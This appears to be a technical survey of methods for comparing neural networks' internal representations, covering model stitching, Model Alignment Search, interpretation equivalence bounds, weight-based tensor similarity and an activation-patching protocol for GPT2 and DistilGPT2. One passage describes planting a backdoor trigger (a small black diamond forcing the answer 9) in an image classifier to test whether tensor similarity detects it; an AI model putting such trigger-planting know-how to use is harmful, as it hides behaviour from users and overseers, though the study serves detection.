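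In a group of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, accuracy on questions about moral choices was 93.5% with the current story's vector, 84.9% with the other story's and 85.9% with no vector. In a group of three Qwen-based models, the two vectors did about equally well, but a general direction towards the right answer raised the right answer's log-odds by 1.98. On a story-completion task, the current story's vector had a small advantage in the Qwen group (0.23 in log-odds) but didn't improve accuracy in either group. So a transferred vector can have a large effect just by pushing the model towards an answer.

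### Model stitching

If two models don't share coordinates, B can't read A's activations directly. Model stitching trains a map T to translate them. The researcher runs A up to some layer, applies T, and feeds the result into B's remaining layers:

stitched(x) = B_late(T(A_early(x)))

Both models' weights stay fixed, and only T changes during training. T is usually a linear map plus a constant. If the stitched network performs about as well as B, A's early layers supply what B's later layers need for the task.

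A researcher can train T to predict the correct labels, to reproduce B's outputs, or to reproduce B's activations at the layer where the models join. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) found that when T is trained for task performance, other layers of a network often score as more similar to a given layer than that layer does to itself. This happens because T produces activations unlike any that the receiving layers normally get. Training T to reproduce the activations instead avoided the problem.

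The main objection to stitching is that the map can create a match between networks that work differently. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) tested this in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They trained one network to classify plain patches of colour and another to recognise handwritten digits in greyscale. They then trained a map from the colour network to the digit network using only colour patches, with each colour assigned to one digit. The digit network had an accuracy of 99% on its own task, and the stitched network reached 100% on the colour patches at every layer.

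Stitching can succeed even when the sender isn't a network. Smith and colleagues generated random clusters of vectors, one per class, and stitched them into a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Accuracy was below 5% at the earliest layers but at least 96% from the third block onwards. If the cluster centres are linearly independent, a linear map can send them to any chosen set of targets, including the receiver's own class centres. Stitching accuracy fell as the clusters became noisier, which supports this explanation. A successful stitch may therefore show only that A separates the classes.

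Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a stricter test based on image differences that don't affect A's activation. They adjust random noise until A's activation is almost the same as for a real image. They train the map on these artificial images to reproduce B's response to them, then test it on real images. If A responds only to colour, an artificial image may match the real image's colour but contain no recognisable object. B would respond differently to the two images, and the map would learn nothing useful.

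In their experiments, B was an ordinary image classifier, and one version of A relied on coloured pixels that revealed the class. The two scored as highly similar in the deep layers under ordinary stitching, but only at chance level under the stricter test. Networks that differed only in their random seed kept much more of their similarity under the stricter test. The evidence so far comes only from image classifiers, and artificial inputs of this kind would be harder to create for text because it consists of discrete tokens.

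A failed stitch is ambiguous too, because training may have missed a good map. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stitched layer 2 of the vision model DINOv2 into another vision model, SigLIP2. Training the map directly on the task gave 25.1% accuracy. Training it first to match SigLIP2's final activations, and then on the task, gave 51.7% with the same models and the same kind of map. They also found that a tiny mismatch where the models join can grow through the later layers, so matching activations only at that point isn't always enough.

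Two baselines help separate what the map contributes from what A contributes. Mai and colleagues insert the same trainable map into a single model to measure how much the map adds by itself. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from an untrained network to measure unwanted learning in the map.

### Stitching as a measure of usable information

Almudévar and Ortega explain what stitching measures in terms of *usable information*, which is how much a layer's activations improve the predictions of a chosen family of predictors. In the four-input example used for RSA, a linear predictor gets no usable information about q from model A's activations, but a predictor that can multiply activations together can determine q exactly.

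Suppose the best available map gives the stitched network a prediction error (cross-entropy) of 0.5, while B's own error is 0.3. Almudévar and Ortega prove that the gap of 0.2 is the usable information about the answer that B's layer has and A's layer lacks, given those maps and B's later layers. If the stitched network has a lower error than B, the gap counts as zero.

A gap of zero in one direction shows only that A's layer has everything B's layer has, so claiming equivalence requires stitching in both directions. In 12,459 comparisons between layers of vision models, the two directions often gave considerably different results.

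They also measured how well each layer's activations could predict the other's after a rotation and a change of scale. This score agreed closely with CKA (R² of 0.94) and RSA (0.91) in fully connected networks. When the score was close to 1, stitching almost always preserved at least 95% of the accuracy, but many pairs with low scores could also be stitched, in line with their proof. They did not test transformers.

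This framework clarifies Smith and colleagues' objection but doesn't remove it. If every red image is a 0 and every green one is a 1, a colour detector and a digit detector have the same information about the label, so they are equivalent by this definition, even though they would classify a green 0 differently.

### Model Alignment Search

Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, makes the transfer more selective by replacing only part of an activation. The method learns a rotation for each model, Q_A and Q_B, that gathers the information relevant to behaviour into the first k dimensions. It then combines A's first k dimensions with the rest of B's and rotates the result back:

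new activation = Q_B⁻¹ [(I − D) Q_B h_B + D Q_A h_A]

Here h_A and h_B are the two activations, and D is a matrix that keeps the first k dimensions and sets the others to zero. The method also allows one overall scaling factor per model. Training covers transfers from A to B, from B to A, and between different inputs within each model. The final score is the accuracy on new transfers in the direction of transfer that performs worst.

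In the main task, a network reads between 1 and 20 object tokens, then a trigger token, and must produce the same number of response tokens as object tokens. If A has read seven object tokens and B has read three, a successful transfer makes B produce seven response tokens.

| Comparison | RSA and CKA | Model Alignment Search |
|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings of two recurrent networks with different seeds | Low RSA | High transfer |
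| Hidden states of a recurrent network and a transformer | Fairly high similarity | Low transfer |

The low RSA score for embeddings comes partly from using rank correlation. Ordinary correlation brought it back almost to its maximum.

The disagreement over hidden states is more informative because it shows that the two models use the count differently, even though both states may well contain it, as RSA and CKA suggest. The recurrent network carries a running count from token to token, so changing its state changes all later responses. The transformer recomputes the count at each step by attending to earlier tokens, so changing one state has little lasting effect.

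Grant also shows why ordinary stitching is such a lenient test. A rank-2 map was enough for nearly perfect stitching between two recurrent networks, whereas Model Alignment Search needed about four dimensions. Stitching replaces the whole activation, so the map only has to produce one activation that works for each answer. In Model Alignment Search, the activation it produces also has to work with whatever else B's state contains.

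Other networks learned to output the count modulo 4 or the count rounded to the nearest multiple of 3. Interventions within each network gave evidence of a single number variable, but this variable transferred less well between networks trained on different tasks. In a more practical test, swapping activations worked better between language models fine-tuned to be toxic than between toxic and non-toxic ones.

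The part the method transfers may include irrelevant activity, and most of the tests used small networks with few seeds. Testing the method on pairs like the colour and digit networks would be useful because the rotations are trained on behaviour.

### Equivalent interpretations

Sun and Toneva try to determine whether two models share an algorithm without first identifying the algorithm. They define an interpretation as a simplified causal description of a model's computation, at a chosen level of detail. Any network that fits the description is an implementation of it. Two interpretations are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other.

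A test called Congruity creates variants of each model by changing components that the task doesn't require. It then checks whether a model's activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other model. The score is 1 if this happens about half the time, as expected when the two models share an interpretation, and 0 if it always happens.

On the task of detecting rearranged numbers, the average Congruity between networks that sort and networks that count was 0.01, compared with 0.43 between networks that use different sorting methods. On completing sentences with the right name, the averages were 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 between the two. The low score between families agrees with earlier circuit studies, which found different circuits in each. The method relies on a circuit search to identify the unneeded components,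 so an error in that search could produce variants that no longer share the original's interpretation.

Sun and Toneva also prove that the distance between two models' activations limits the distance between their interpretations from above and below:

d_interp ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + 2ω + d_repr + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ

d_interp ≥ (d_repr − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) / (L + 1)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| d_interp | The furthest that an implementation of one interpretation can be from the nearest implementation of the other |
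| d_repr | The error in predicting each model's activations linearly from the other's |
| κ₁, κ₂ | The largest distance between two implementations of the same interpretation |
| δ₁, δ₂ | The error in converting linearly between a layer's activations and the model's output |
| Δ | The largest difference between the two models' outputs |
| ω | The error in recovering the relevant parts of a circuit from the activations |
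| L | How strongly a change in the circuit can affect the activations |

The proof makes four main assumptions:

- a small change in a circuit causes at most a proportional change in the activations, so L is finite
- the two models' outputs never differ by more than Δ
- the distance between implementations depends only on a fixed set of observable quantities in the circuit
- the activations are enough to recover those quantities to within ω, without magnifying differences between the models.

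Suppose κ₁ and κ₂ are 0.3, δ₁, δ₂ and ω are 0.05, Δ is 0.1 and L is 1. If d_repr is 0.5, the distance between the interpretations is between 0.15 and 1.4. If d_repr is 0, that distance could still be as large as 0.9. Very different activations can therefore prove that the interpretations differ, but identical activations are weak evidence that the interpretations are similar unless the κ terms are small. The κ terms are large for abstract descriptions such as "sorts the list", which fit many dissimilar circuits.

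The δ terms may be the hardest to keep small, because they require a layer's activations to be nearly a linear function of the output. For example, if a network sorts ten numbers before answering yes or no, its activations at the sorting stage contain much more information than the answer. The bounds are still the strongest formal case for using similarity as evidence about algorithms, but the Congruity experiments are more persuasive in practice, because the variants show how much two implementations of one interpretation normally differ.

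### Comparing functions from weights alone

All of these tests use a finite set of inputs. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, avoid this limit with tensor similarity, which compares two networks' functions using only their weights. The networks must use multiplication as their only nonlinearity. Instead of an ordinary MLP layer, they have a *bilinear* layer:

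output = D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx))

L, R and D are weight matrices, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A product of two linear attention patterns also has to replace the softmax in attention. The whole network then computes a polynomial, and its coefficients form a tensor, which is a table with several indices.

For example, one network computes (x + y)(x − y) with a single neuron, and another computes x² − y² with two. These are the same function, but their coefficient tables differ:

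| Network | x·x | x·y | y·x | y·y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x + y)(x − y) | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| x² − y² | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The cosine similarity between the rows is 0.71. Since x·y and y·x are always equal, tensor similarity averages their coefficients before computing the cosine. This makes both of these coefficients 0 in the top row, and the tensor similarity is 1. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues prove that tensor similarity is 1 exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other on every possible input.

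They tested the measure on a network that reads house numbers in photographs. They added a backdoor by training it to answer 9 whenever an image contained a small black diamond. The network gave that answer for 96% of images with the diamond, and its accuracy on ordinary test images was 81%. The table shows how clearly each measure separated checkpoints from before and after the change. Separation is the similarity within the two groups minus the similarity between them.

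| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Cosine similarity of the weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity detected the change without any images, although the clearer result for the digit 9 requires knowing which digit to examine. The method also works on a two-layer language model with the modified attention, but not on standard transformers such as GPT2 or Llama. The version tested here averages over normally distributed random inputs, which may give a lot of weight to differences that never matter for real text. Tensor similarity also compares the functions that networks compute, not the steps they use, so two complete networks that sort by different methods would score 1. The developers' blog post, also called *When Are Two Networks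 the Same?*, notes that the measure can locate a difference without explaining what it is.

### A protocol for one pair of MLP layers

The layer 9 MLP in GPT2 and the layer 4 MLP in DistilGPT2 make a good test case, because the student's layer probably began as a copy of the teacher's. Suppose we claim that both layers write the next number in a sequence at the last token, and that later layers use that number in the same way.

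The researcher needs prompts of equal length with several different answers. They use half of the prompts to compute means and, if the embeddings suggest that the models don't share coordinates, to fit a Procrustes alignment. The steps below use the other half.

1. **Centred cosine.** Subtract each layer's mean, compute the cosine for each prompt, and average. Report the ratio of the lengths as well. If matching prompts score no higher than mismatched ones, the layers don't write the same vectors. They could still carry the same information in another form, but that is a weaker claim and needs RSA or a learned map to support it.

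2. **PCA.** Average each model's centred activations by correct answer, fit one PCA to both sets of means, and plot the individual activations too. If the answers have clearly different arrangements in the two models, the claim of a shared representation fails. If they merely overlap in one model, try a linear probe before rejecting the match, because the number may have little variance.

3. **Baselines.** Run a permutation test, then compare DistilGPT2's layer with all the other MLP layers in GPT2. The match isn't specific if several of them score as high as layer 9. If the score is just as high on unrelated text, it is no evidence of a shared role in number sequences.

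4. **Ablation.** Replace each layer's activation with its mean and measure the loss in logits and as a percentage. If one model loses most of its preference for the right answer and the other loses almost none, the layers don't have the same role, unless another component is compensating. If ablation does as much damage on an unrelated task, it doesn't support a specific role in counting.

5. **Patching within each model.** Insert a layer's activation from a "5" prompt into the same model's run on a "9" prompt. If R is near 0 in either model, that layer's activation isn't enough to change the answer, and the claim that it supplies the next number is in trouble before any transfer between models. Otherwise, R is the reference value for the next step.

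6. **Patching between the models.** Repeat the test with the other model's activation, scaled to the receiving layer's usual length, and subtract the effect of a patch from the same prompt. Do this in both directions. If R is far below the reference value, the receiving model can't use the other layer's activation as it uses its own. Success in only one direction refutes the claim that the layers are interchangeable.

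7. **New prompts.** Repeat the patching with different filler words and larger numbers, without refitting anything. If the transfer now fails while patching within each model still works, the match holds only for the original kind of prompt.
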